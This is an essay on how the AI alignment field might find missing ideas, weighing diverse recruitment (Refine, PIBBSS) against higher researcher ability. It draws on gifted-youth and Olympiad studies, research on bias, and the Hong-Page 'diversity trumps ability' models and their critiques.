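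Researchers who came to the field by another route can help test its shared assumptions. One, with a background in numerical computing, started on AI safety before reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought many others in, and despite disliking MIRI's approach. This researcher thought in terms of systems with limited accuracy and found that the classic arguments needed some repair to fit them, but didn't think the repair was especially hard. If most outsiders had that experience, the field's shared assumptions would look fairly sound. But one case proves little, and this researcher had begun talking to people in the field almost immediately.

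### Refine's search for unusual minds

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried to recruit new *conceptual* researchers, who work out how to think about alignment. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, Refine, wanted each of them to have a radically different agenda. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) blames the shortage of such researchers on existing training, in which newcomers either learn from an established researcher and absorb that person's assumptions, or work alone and get hardly any feedback. Refine therefore offered a generalist mentor, Shimi, who would criticise participants' ideas without steering them towards his own agenda. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment research works, then ten weeks proposing ideas, discussing them and writing them up.

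Shimi selected participants first for resourcefulness, then for access to strange ideas, and only then for understanding of alignment. The five participants varied much more in nationality than in what they had been thinking about. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, but two were already deeply involved in the field and two more had thought about alignment a lot on their own, so only one was relatively new to it. The preparatory reading was five essays that gave several views of the problem, all by established alignment researchers, including Christiano, Wentworth and Soares.

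By Shimi's standard, none of the five succeeded. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, which weren't radically different from existing ones, one was still developing an agenda, one had moved to building up the field, and one needed more training. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) attributes this mostly to recruitment. Shimi had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, and concluded that there was "no way" of getting a linguist or a sociologist that way. Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation.

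A trial with five people over three months is too small and short to show that the idea was bad. If one such recruit in twenty would develop a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none 77% of the time. If one in three would, the chance of none falls to 13%. Refine's record is therefore some evidence against a rate as high as one in three, but almost no evidence against one in twenty, which would still be excellent for a field that needs one missing idea.

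### PIBBSS looks outside the field

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) came closer to recruiting people with different knowledge. It pairs researchers who study brains, evolution, economies and other complex systems with mentors from alignment. The 20 fellows of 2022 included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists and two economists. The organisers still considered their reach into legal theory, political theory and sociology a failure.

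| | Refine, 2022 | PIBBSS, 2022 | PIBBSS, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 participants | 20 fellows | 12 projects |
| Organisers' view of the research | No radically new agenda | Interesting progress by at least 6–10 fellows | More complete work than in 2023 |
| Written work | About 25 forum posts | Less than they wanted | More of it ready to publish |
| Mentors' view | Shimi was the only mentor | 8 of 10 found it at least as good a use of their time | 6 of 8 rated the results 7/10 or higher |

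The organisers had worried that people from distant fields wouldn't stay in alignment. After the first summer, they believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, some of whom changed careers or research topics, but they said it was too early to judge. They also found that academic careers conflicted with the programme's aims. Fellows tended to aim for something like a journal paper, which they couldn't finish in three months, when a forum post would have got their ideas criticised sooner. People have to stay involved in another discipline to be a source of variety, so they will often have this problem.

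By 2024, according to the organisers' account of the third fellowship, fellows were more senior and worked more on present-day AI systems. One of them, Matthew Clarke, came from biomedical research and studied the "features" that a common interpretability tool extracts from a neural network. Clarke found that these features don't occur independently of one another, which challenged a basic assumption about the tool. Here a newcomer noticed something useful, though within a research programme that was already popular. The organisers seem to have noticed the shift in the fellows' work, since they planned to balance technical and theoretical work better the following year.

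These results depend heavily on who was judging. Mentors from the field can tell whether a fellow has made progress on a problem they know, but they are less able to judge work that questions whether that problem is the right one. Five established researchers, including Wentworth, had agreed to look at Refine's output and say whether it excited them. The feedback Shimi reports is about how well participants understood alignment. That understanding is easier to judge, and people who think like the judges can show it more easily.

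Neither programme compared its participants with similar applicants it had turned down, so nobody knows what the participants would have done without it. The programmes also didn't measure whether other researchers later used the participants' ideas, or whether the participants caught errors that insiders had missed. Those two outcomes would show whether different recruits reduce a shared blind spot. An organiser could still follow up the 2022 fellows' work to see whether other researchers used their ideas.

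Recruiting more widely is also hard because many suitable people rule themselves out. A member of the effective altruist student community suggested that students outside mathematics and machine learning conclude they can't contribute to technical alignment, because career advice mostly describes existing agendas, which need those subjects. Shimi thinks such requirements are mistaken, since a lot of good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics. But the requirements have some basis, as PIBBSS's organisers found that some fellows lacked the technical background to connect their ideas to current AI systems.

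### The portfolio reply

The organisers of MATS, which trains far more people than Refine or PIBBSS, say they already support a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that could pay off in different circumstances. They have backed interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, Wentworth's theoretical work and governance research, among other things. These agendas differ a good deal in method and in their assumptions about future AI, and it makes sense to fund several if nobody knows which will work.

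Shimi's original objection was that a programme like this trains people for agendas that already have leaders. A portfolio can protect the field against backing the wrong existing agenda, but it can't include an approach nobody has thought of. The researchers in AE Studio's survey doubted that current agendas cover the plausible approaches. Even so, Shimi stopped running Refine after one cohort, partly because MATS was training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to borrowing some of Refine's ideas.

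## Does higher ability bring more discoveries and fewer errors of judgment?

Refine and PIBBSS were too small to show whom the field should recruit. The evidence about ability is much better, because psychologists have followed thousands of very able children into middle age. The case for smarter researchers depends on higher ability bringing both more good ideas and better judgment about which ideas are good. Newton's physics and his decades of alchemy suggest that one person can be outstanding at producing good ideas and much less reliable at judging them.

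### Does ability stop mattering at some point?

Many people believe that extra intelligence makes no difference above a certain level, most often an IQ of 120. In a 2005 letter to the journal *Science*, 79 academic administrators and scientists said there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth contradicts them. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded it in 1971, and it has followed more than 5,000 people, most of them identified at about 12 or 13. Nearly all very able children get top marks on tests designed for their age, so these tests can't distinguish an able child from an exceptional one. Stanley therefore gave them the SAT four or five years early.

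*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) compared how many people in three ability groups had a doctorate, including law and medical degrees, by age 33. The share was about 25% in the group from the top 1% of ability, just over 30% in the group from the top 0.5%, and more than 50% in the group from the top 0.01%. The figure for the whole American population was about 1%.

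Stanley's team had recruited these groups over ten years, so some of the gap might reflect changes during that time. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) therefore compared 1,975 people within the top 1%. The top quarter had averaged 620 on the maths section of the SAT and the bottom quarter 455. Twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, more patents, higher incomes and more tenured posts at leading universities.

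*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared 1,586 people with others who had the same level of degree. Those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific paper, which suggests that the scores did more than help people get into better degree programmes. The gap between doctorate holders probably understates the effect of ability, because people who earn a doctorate despite lower scores are likely to have more of something else, such as determination.

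Ability alone is still far from enough to produce discoveries. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) gives results for two groups from the top 1 in 10,000 in ability, one from Stanley's study and one from a similar programme at Duke University. In the first group, 24% had published a peer-reviewed paper and 15% had a patent, compared with 39% and 9% in the second. These rates are many times the national average, but most people in both groups had not published a peer-reviewed paper. As Dai observed about AI risk, intelligence doesn't determine what people choose to work on.

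The kind of ability matters too. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman selected a group of gifted children with a highly verbal test, and he rejected two future winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, based on their scores. Stanley's team tested 563 of its participants on spatial ability, such as imagining objects in three dimensions. Among the 160 who had made a creative contribution by the age of 48, SAT scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of contribution they made, and adding spatial ability raised this to 18%. Enhancement aimed at a test score could likewise miss abilities that the test doesn't measure.

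### How much of this is selection?

According to Nature (2016), Stanley wanted to nurture the intellect of the children he studied and improve their chances of changing the world. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* quotes a critic who complained that 95% of the participants in one of the studies had skipped grades or otherwise sped up their education. It is therefore misleading to attribute the whole difference between them and the general population to ability.

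Comparisons between participants are less vulnerable to this criticism. If nearly all participants got special schooling, it can't explain why some did better than others, unless the highest scorers got more of it. They may have, since the programme matched teaching to how fast each child learned. Wealth and ambitious parents could also raise both a child's scores and their later success. But *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* reports that researchers have found similar differences within the top 1% in random samples, where participants had no special programme in common.

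### From the Olympiad to the Fields Medal

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) studied a group closer to the alignment field's idea of a brilliant recruit. They followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth 42 points in total. The average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

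| Later result | Change for each extra point | Gap between people from low-income and high-income countries with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 1 percentage point more likely | 15 percentage points less likely |
| Publications in mathematics | 2.6% more | 34% fewer |
| Citations in mathematics | 4.3% more | 56% fewer |

Scores on the hardest problems predicted later success better than scores on the easier ones. The advantage was largest for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. This figure depends on very few people, since only about nine contestants (0.2%) won a Fields Medal. Former contestants were among the four winners in 2026, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among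 the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026).

Selection is a problem here too, because national federations choose the contestants and some teams are harder to get into than others. The regressions compare contestants from the same country and year, which removes much of this problem. Luck on the day probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. But the score reflects training as well as natural ability, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate the two.

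The last column of the table gives a sense of how much ability matters compared with circumstances. Coming from a low-income country reduced a contestant's publications by about as much as scoring 12 fewer points, which is more than one standard deviation. Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of this is due to worse universities, lack of money or people preferring other careers. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals, so many talented people elsewhere presumably never reach the contest. A field short of able researchers could look for some of them long before anyone can enhance people's ability.

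### Why the results don't extend far beyond Einstein

These studies cover only the existing range of human intelligence. The benefits of ability don't plateau within that range, so they are unlikely to stop just above it, but we can infer little from this about how large they would be further up.

IQ test-makers rank people and convert the ranks into scores on a bell curve, so an IQ point isn't a fixed amount of intelligence in the way that a metre is a fixed length. On that scale, the most intelligent of eight billion people would score about 195. A higher score has no meaning because nobody would rank there, so "thirty points beyond Einstein" doesn't specify a known amount of intelligence.

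We also can't infer from a correlation between people what would happen if someone changed one person. Children with high scores often also have good health, good schools and years of practice. Enhancement might raise a person's scores without giving them these other advantages.

Counts of papers and patents may also measure the wrong thing. A researcher who publishes twice as much may just be quicker at finding what colleagues would have found anyway, which would do little to correct a blind spot they all share. The results on the hardest Olympiad problems and the Fields Medal are the best evidence here that high ability also lets people find what others would miss. But those results come from mathematics, where proofs can be checked, while enhanced alignment researchers would often have to rely on their own judgment.

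### Are intelligent people fairer to the other side?

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West have long studied whether intelligent people reason with less bias, including *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments by whether they support what one already believes. They asked people to rate factual statements and compared groups with different stakes in whether the statements were true. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who drank more were less willing to accept that drinking is harmful. George W. Bush's voters were more likely than John Kerry's to think that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer.

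If intelligence reduced this bias, the gap between smokers and non-smokers would be narrower among the more intelligent. Stanovich and West found very little sign of that, and other measures of myside bias gave the same result. Many of the participants were university students, who differ less in ability than the general public, and that makes any correlation look weaker. This narrower range probably isn't the whole explanation, because other biases do decline with ability in similar samples.

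West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, asked people how prone they and others were to several well-known errors. The *bias blind spot* is the belief that other people are more biased than oneself, the individual version of the overconfidence that Yudkowsky and Soares hope greater intelligence will cure. More intelligent people had a slightly *larger* blind spot. Of the 28 correlations between the blind spot and measures of ability and thinking style, 24 were positive and 17 were statistically significant. In a sample of 482, the correlation between SAT scores and the combined measure of the blind spot was significant at the 0.1% level. With that many people, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough to reach that level, and it would explain only about 2% of the differences between people.

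This result became well known through a New Yorker article, "Why smart people are stupid", which exaggerated it. A LessWrong post, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, points out that the paper itself says twice that most biases weaken as ability rises. The blind spot is an exception, and it might be partly justified, because someone who really is less biased than average is right to say so. West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the actual errors.

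The pattern fits poorly with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Intelligence helps people with many standard reasoning problems, where the difficulty is working out the answer, but it seems to help much less when the answer is unwelcome or is about themselves.

### The skin cream experiment

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) went further and suggested that ability can make bias worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed Americans a small table of results and asked what it implied. In one version, the table was about a skin cream. About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with about 84% of those who didn't, so the correct answer is that the cream does harm. At first sight it seems to work, because more of its users got better than got worse. People who are good with numbers are more likely to get the right answer.

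Other participants saw the same kind of table, but it showed whether crime had gone up or down in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Liberals and conservatives tended to find the answer that suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues found that the most numerate people disagreed most, although they should have disagreed least if poor reasoning were the only problem. Their explanation is that numerate people did the extra calculation only when they disliked the obvious answer.

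The result has not held up well, though it would help explain how a brilliant researcher could go wrong. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, ran a version of the experiment about immigration with 746 Western Europeans. People again favoured answers that suited their politics, but the more numerate ones weren't more polarised. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* also reports bias overall but no extra bias among more numerate people. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists several more failed replications, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and a 2023 study that tried to address objections to the earlier replications.

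In an email that Gelman (2018) published, Kahan objected that it was misleading to call one failed study a replication, because it differed from his experiment in size and in how much its participants varied in numeracy and ideology. Size matters because testing whether numerate people are *more* polarised requires comparing the gap between liberals and conservatives among more numerate people with the same gap among less numerate people. That comparison is about twice as noisy as a measurement of the overall gap, so it needs about four times as many participants for the same precision. A small study could easily miss a real effect. But it gets harder to attribute the failures to small samples as more studies fail, especially those designed with his criticism in mind.

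So numeracy probably doesn't make people more biased, or at least not reliably. The weaker claim that it doesn't make them immune to bias has held up better, since people who were good with numbers still showed bias even in the failed replications. This is evidence against the view that intelligence removes bias.

### Is this like judging one's own research?

A participant in these experiments spends a few minutes on a table about gun control and loses nothing by getting it wrong. An alignment researcher has far more knowledge, might spend five years on a theory, and knows that mistakes could be disastrous. Colleagues would also be eager to find flaws in the theory.

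Other differences make the researcher's position worse. A researcher's salary and reputation may both depend on one idea, while people judging a skin cream usually have neither at stake. The people best placed to criticise the idea may also be friends who share its assumptions, as they often would be in a small field.

These experiments also don't measure mistakes like the alchemists', which people make because they lack a concept they need. Greater intelligence might help much more with those. In alignment, someone might wrongly believe that a training method works because they are attached to it, or because they have never thought of the situation in which it fails. Stanovich and West's results are relevant to the first case, but the studies of output may be a better guide to the second.

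A more direct test would be to ask mathematicians how sure they are of steps in their unfinished proofs, and then have a computer check the completed proofs. If 99% of the steps that the best mathematicians called 99% certain were correct, compared with about 80% for ordinary mathematicians, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. Mathematics would be an easy case, because mathematicians get used to having their mistakes pointed out, but the test would at least measure people's confidence in their own work.

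### Autism and rational judgment

Better judgment might come from a different cognitive profile rather than from more intelligence. Autism is one candidate, because psychologists have linked it to both scientific talent and resistance to bias.

In 2001 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published a questionnaire about autistic traits, such as close attention to detail and difficulty with social situations. Science students at Cambridge scored higher on it than students of the humanities or social sciences, and mathematicians scored highest. Winners of a British mathematics olympiad also scored higher than the general public. Most of these people still scored well below the level typical of autistic adults. One item is about being fascinated by numbers, which mathematicians are likely to agree with even if they have no other autistic traits.

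The evidence on judgment began with small experiments. *Explaining Enhanced Logical Consistency during Decision Making in Autism* (De Martino, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) studied the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on how the same options are described. For example, keeping £20 out of £50 is the same as losing £30, but most people are more inclined to gamble when they hear about the loss. Autistic participants were less affected by the wording. *Reasoning on the Autism Spectrum* then reported that autistic people rely more on deliberate reasoning and less on intuition. It compared 17 autistic men and boys with 18 others, and measured autistic traits in 95 people from the general population.

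Rozenkrantz, D'Mello and Gabrieli (2021), in *Enhanced rationality in autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed this kind of research and concluded that autistic people make more objective judgments and less biased decisions. Studies of this size are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. With 17 people in one group and 18 in the other, a difference has to be about 0.7 of a standard deviation to reach statistical significance, so small studies that find a significant difference tend to report a large one.

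Later work is less encouraging. Bastan, Beck and Surtees, in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*, tested reasoning about both social and non-social matters. Autistic participants described themselves as less intuitive than non-autistic participants did, but the two groups' performance did not differ meaningfully. This may matter to researchers who believe people can teach themselves to doubt their own reasoning, since people can sincerely describe themselves as careful reasoners without reasoning differently from anyone else.

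Some evidence still supports the idea. Researchers with opposing predictions also ran a joint experiment on irrelevant learning, such as choosing the option on the left because the last winning option happened to be on the left. People who reported an autism diagnosis did this substantially less than others. That is a real advantage on one narrow task, but nobody has tested whether it helps people spot flaws in their own theories. It would also be a poor reason to hire or reject anyone, because the differences are between group averages and autistic people vary a great deal. Whether neurodivergent people improve a team's work is a separate question.

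### What smarter people would need in order to stop being overconfident

The earlier invented example gives some idea of how strong the connection between intelligence and judgment would have to be. In it, one proposal in a hundred would work, and researchers endorsed 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Suppose, generously, that enhancement adds 50 IQ points, the most Benson-Tilsen considers, and changes only how often people endorse bad proposals. Suppose too, again generously, that judgment follows a bell curve, that its correlation with intelligence is entirely causal, and that this correlation stays the same beyond the present human range.

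| Correlation between intelligence and judgment | Bad proposals endorsed | Chance that an endorsed proposal works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 39% |

The studies of myside bias and the bias blind spot support the top row, or at best something between the first two rows. With a correlation of 0.2, it would take about 135 extra IQ points to cut false endorsements to 1%. Yudkowsky and Soares need something closer to the bottom row, and even there most endorsed proposals would fail. They can reasonably say that recognising a bad alignment proposal is mostly a hard technical problem, and that more intelligent people are better at such problems. If so, the Olympiad results are more relevant than those on smokers. But they hope for people who succeed whenever they expect to. That requires people to judge themselves accurately, and research on living people offers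 very little evidence that higher intelligence makes them do so.

They could also argue that judgment improves sharply somewhere beyond the present range of ability, even though it hardly improves within it. Nobody can rule that out, but the success of very intelligent people at mathematics and science isn't evidence for it, because those people are within the present range. Enhanced researchers would probably have more good ideas than anyone alive, but they might be just as sure of their bad ones.

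## When can a diverse group beat a more able one?

The studies of gifted children compare individuals, but alignment researchers can build on each other's work. When one of them gets stuck, a colleague who thinks differently may be able to continue from there, even if that colleague is less able overall. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) describes a simple model in which this effect is strong enough for a randomly chosen group to beat a group of the best problem solvers. Hong and Page summarized the result as "diversity trumps ability", and people have since used the slogan to argue for hiring policies, university diversity requirements and democracy.

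### A small ring

In the model, the possible answers to a problem are positions on a ring, each with a value, and the aim is to find the highest value. Each *agent* is a search procedure with a fixed list of step sizes. For each step size, it checks the position that many places clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher value. Agents in a group take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can improve. The score of an agent or a group is the average value it ends on across all starting positions.

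An invented ring with six positions is small enough to work through by hand.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 60 |

Suppose three agents have step sizes of one, two and three places respectively. Position 1 follows position 6. The next table gives the value each agent ends on from each starting position.

| Start | One-step agent | Two-step agent | Three-step agent | Two one-step agents | Two-step and three-step agents |
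|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 53.3 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 60 |

The one-step agent is the best individual, but a second copy of it adds nothing, because both copies get stuck in the same places. The two weaker agents get stuck in different places. If they start at position 2, the two-step agent finds only a 10 and stays put. The three-step agent moves to position 5, worth 30, and gets stuck. The two-step agent then moves to position 1 and on to position 3, worth 50, where it gets stuck. Finally, the three-step agent jumps to position 6.

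The result holds even without copies. The two best individuals, the one-step and two-step agents, average 55 when they work together, still less than the 60 that the two worst achieve.

### The original simulation

Hong and Page's ring had 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had three different step sizes from 1 to 12, in a particular order, which makes 1,320 possible agents. Hong and Page compared the ten agents that scored highest individually to ten picked at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

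| Set-up | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

This result is easy to reproduce. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment on 1,000 rings with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of them.

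The best agents lose because they resemble one another. On one of the rings that Grim and colleagues describe, the nine best agents all had step sizes 4 and 12 in their lists, and together they used only five of the twelve possible sizes. Nine random agents would use about eleven. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls this expert homogeneity. If a task has a few best strategies, the people who are best at it will tend to share them.

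The differences in ability were small, though. In the one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best of the 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so the average ability of a randomly chosen group was about a point and a half lower than that of a group of the best agents. The argument over alignment is very different, because Yudkowsky thinks hardly anyone can do the work at all.

### The theorem

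Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they offered as an account of the logic behind the simulation. It concerns a pool of agents who are looking for the single best answer, and it makes these assumptions:

- No agent ever moves to a worse answer, and an agent that has stopped can't improve by trying again.
- No agent finds the best answer from every starting point.
- For every answer except the best one, at least one agent in the pool can find an improvement.
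- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.

Agents are drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, with probability one there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents does better than a group of the N₁ best agents from a separate random draw of N.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticizes both the theorem and the simulation. She explains the proof with a die whose faces stand for the six agents in the pool, with agent 1 the best. The random group is chosen by throwing the die 50 times. It will almost certainly include all six agents (the chance is about 99.9%), and by the third assumption all six together always find the best answer. The able group is the best 50 agents from 10,000 throws, which will almost certainly be 50 copies of agent 1. Fifty copies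 do no better than one, and by the second assumption agent 1 sometimes fails, so the random group wins.

Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that the whole pool of people always succeeds and that no single member always does, then compares the pool with one member. It also relies on identical copies of people, so an employer can't use it to choose among real applicants. Page had offered it as hiring advice in a 2007 book, where he called the claim as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

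Thompson also found a gap in the proof. The third assumption requires only that some agent *moves* from each answer, but Hong and Page treat it as requiring that some agent improves on that answer. If two answers are equally good, an agent could move from one to the other and gain nothing, so a whole group might get stuck there. Ruling out ties closes the gap. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, lists ten assumptions that the theorem needs, including an unlimited supply of copies and a single scale of value that all the agents share.

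The simulation doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions either. Every agent gets stuck at the second-highest value on the ring unless the highest is within reach. With 2,000 positions and steps of up to 20, the highest is within reach only about 1% of the time. So the theorem can't fully explain the simulation's results, which have to be judged separately.

### How good are the replies?

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, replied that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that Thompson doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. This is partly fair, because social scientists often use very simple models to show how something could happen, and an easily proved theorem is still true. But Page went well beyond that in his hiring advice.

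Thompson's most interesting objection is that the random group wins because it is random, not because it is diverse. Computer scientists have known for decades that random choices can improve a search. Thompson reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and all did worse than the typical random group.

Kuehn thinks Thompson's discussion of randomness has considerable value, but Grim and colleagues reject it. Hong and Page's measure compares lists entry by entry, so it counts (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups, without any random choice, to cover as many step sizes as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. Singer made a similar case in a separate 2019 paper. Random groups do well because they cover many different steps, and groups designed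 to cover more do better still, which seems to settle the point in Hong and Page's favour.

It is easy to measure the wrong kind of diversity. Thompson's groups got the highest possible diversity score and still did worse than random groups, because the score didn't measure what helps the search. A recruiter who counts nationalities or degree subjects could make the same mistake.

### Experts or lucky agents?

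The "best" agents in the original simulation aren't really experts, because an expert should also do well on new problems of the same type. The values on the ring are random, so the steps that work well on one ring are no more likely than any others to work on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest calling these agents lucky.

To model that, they smoothed the ring by giving random values only to some positions and joining these with straight lines, so that neighbouring answers had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the randomly valued positions. On smoother rings, agents that did well on one tended to do well on others. Nearly all the best agents had a step of 1, which lets an agent climb any slope. As the rings got smoother, nearly all of these agents also had a step of 12, which can get an agent across a valley.

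The group of best agents beat the random group when the smoothing factor was above about 4. Its advantage was small but consistent, about half a percent at a smoothing factor of 6, whereas random groups had won by about 2% on the original rings. So in this model, the best agents start to win at roughly the point where their ability becomes a skill that carries over.

Other changes restore diversity's advantage. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents win if the largest possible step is 12, but random agents win again once it reaches 24, because there are more useful steps for a uniform group to miss. Larger groups also favour random agents, as does a "tournament", in which everyone searches from the same point at once and the group starts the next round from the best result. Mixed groups of best and random agents often beat groups of either kind alone.

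In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and argue that, even if diversity sometimes beats ability, these models don't give reliable evidence about when. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, thinks critics have been too quick to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. The safest reading is that diversity can beat ability, depending on the problem, the range of methods available and how the group works together.

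### Dividing a field's work

A research field is bigger than a team, and its members choose which approach to pursue rather than all working from the same current best answer. In the early 1990s the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a field should divide its people between approaches, and whether scientists acting in their own interest would divide themselves that way.

Suppose 20 researchers can choose between two approaches, exactly one of which can work. They all think the first has a 70% chance of being the right one and the second has a 30% chance. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 20% chance of solving the problem. If everyone chooses the likelier approach, the field succeeds about 69% of the time. If 12 work on the first approach and 8 on the second, it succeeds about 90% of the time, although those 8 are working on something they expect to fail.

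Kitcher argued that selfishness can help. Suppose the researchers on a successful approach share the credit equally. With all 20 on the popular approach, each can expect about 3.5% of the credit on average. The first to switch to the rival has a 6% chance of getting all of it. People keep switching until about 16 are left on the popular approach and 4 are on the rival. The field then has an 86% chance of success, which is most of what a perfect planner could achieve.

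This depends on people eventually getting credit for being right. If Yudkowsky is correct that alignment researchers can't recognise progress, they will get credit for whatever their colleagues and funders already like, so ambitious researchers will tend towards the popular approach.

### Settling too early

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how a field might abandon a good approach. In his models, scientists choose between methods without knowing which is better. They try the one that looks best so far and share the results with the people they are connected to. Communities in which everybody heard every result settled on the worse method more often than communities with fewer connections. An unlucky run of early results can lead everyone to drop the better method at once, and then nobody gathers the evidence that would show its merits. When scientists have fewer connections, some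 of them keep using the better method for longer.

In Zollman's example, a large study in 1954 wrongly concluded that bacteria don't live in the human stomach, and for about thirty years most researchers set aside the idea that bacteria cause ulcers.

Michelini and Osorio note in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (2025) that later work found this effect only when the problem is especially hard. Fewer connections also make a community slower, which is a real drawback for alignment researchers, who may have only a few years. But Wu, in *Better than best* (2024), describes a way to avoid settling too early without talking less. In Wu's simulations, groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen approach that was better than their own could outperform groups whose members always switched to the best one they knew of. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General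 Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that results like these all arise because groups do better if something stops them from agreeing too soon.

It also matters where a field puts its unusual members. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that it's best to mix people with different abilities but keep people with similar knowledge together. Grouping people by knowledge led to better results in the long run because the community as a whole stayed varied. If this applies to alignment, putting one biologist on each team would be a mistake, because the biologists would gradually come to think like everyone else. Groups of people who share an outside background would stay different for longer, which is an argument for separate institutes over fellowships that turn outsiders into ordinary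 members of the field.

Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon made a stronger claim for unconventional scientists in 2009. In their model, scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches, where two hills represent important results. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. Mavericks did much better than followers, and adding even a few helped a community of followers. Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson replied in 2015 that deliberately seeking novelty isn't necessarily the best strategy. They also argued that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions about dividing labour rested on errors, and questioned whether learning from others helps on very complex problems.

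Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, points out that the original model has the strange implication that every scientist should be a maverick. Thoma blames implausible modelling choices and presents a different landscape model in which a mixture can be best. At most, this work supports having some alignment researchers who look where others haven't, and it gives no good reason to fill the field with contrarians.

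### Do the assumptions fit alignment?

The theorem's most important assumption is that somebody in the pool can always improve on the current answer. This rules out both a blind spot shared by everyone in the pool and the view that alignment is too hard for anyone alive. The theorem therefore can't show whether a varied group of present-day people would succeed, because it assumes that they would if enough of them worked together. Using it to argue against Yudkowsky and Soares is circular, because they deny that assumption.

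The assumption is more plausible for a pool of everyone alive than for the people now working on alignment. If economists or immunologists already know the missing idea, a wider search could find it without anyone smarter than Einstein. But a pool that large is hard to cover by hiring at random. In the simulation, nine random agents cover most of the twelve step sizes. If there were 10,000 relevant kinds of knowledge and each recruit had three of them, 20 recruits could cover at most 60. Random hiring would almost certainly miss the right one, so a recruiter would need some idea of where to look.

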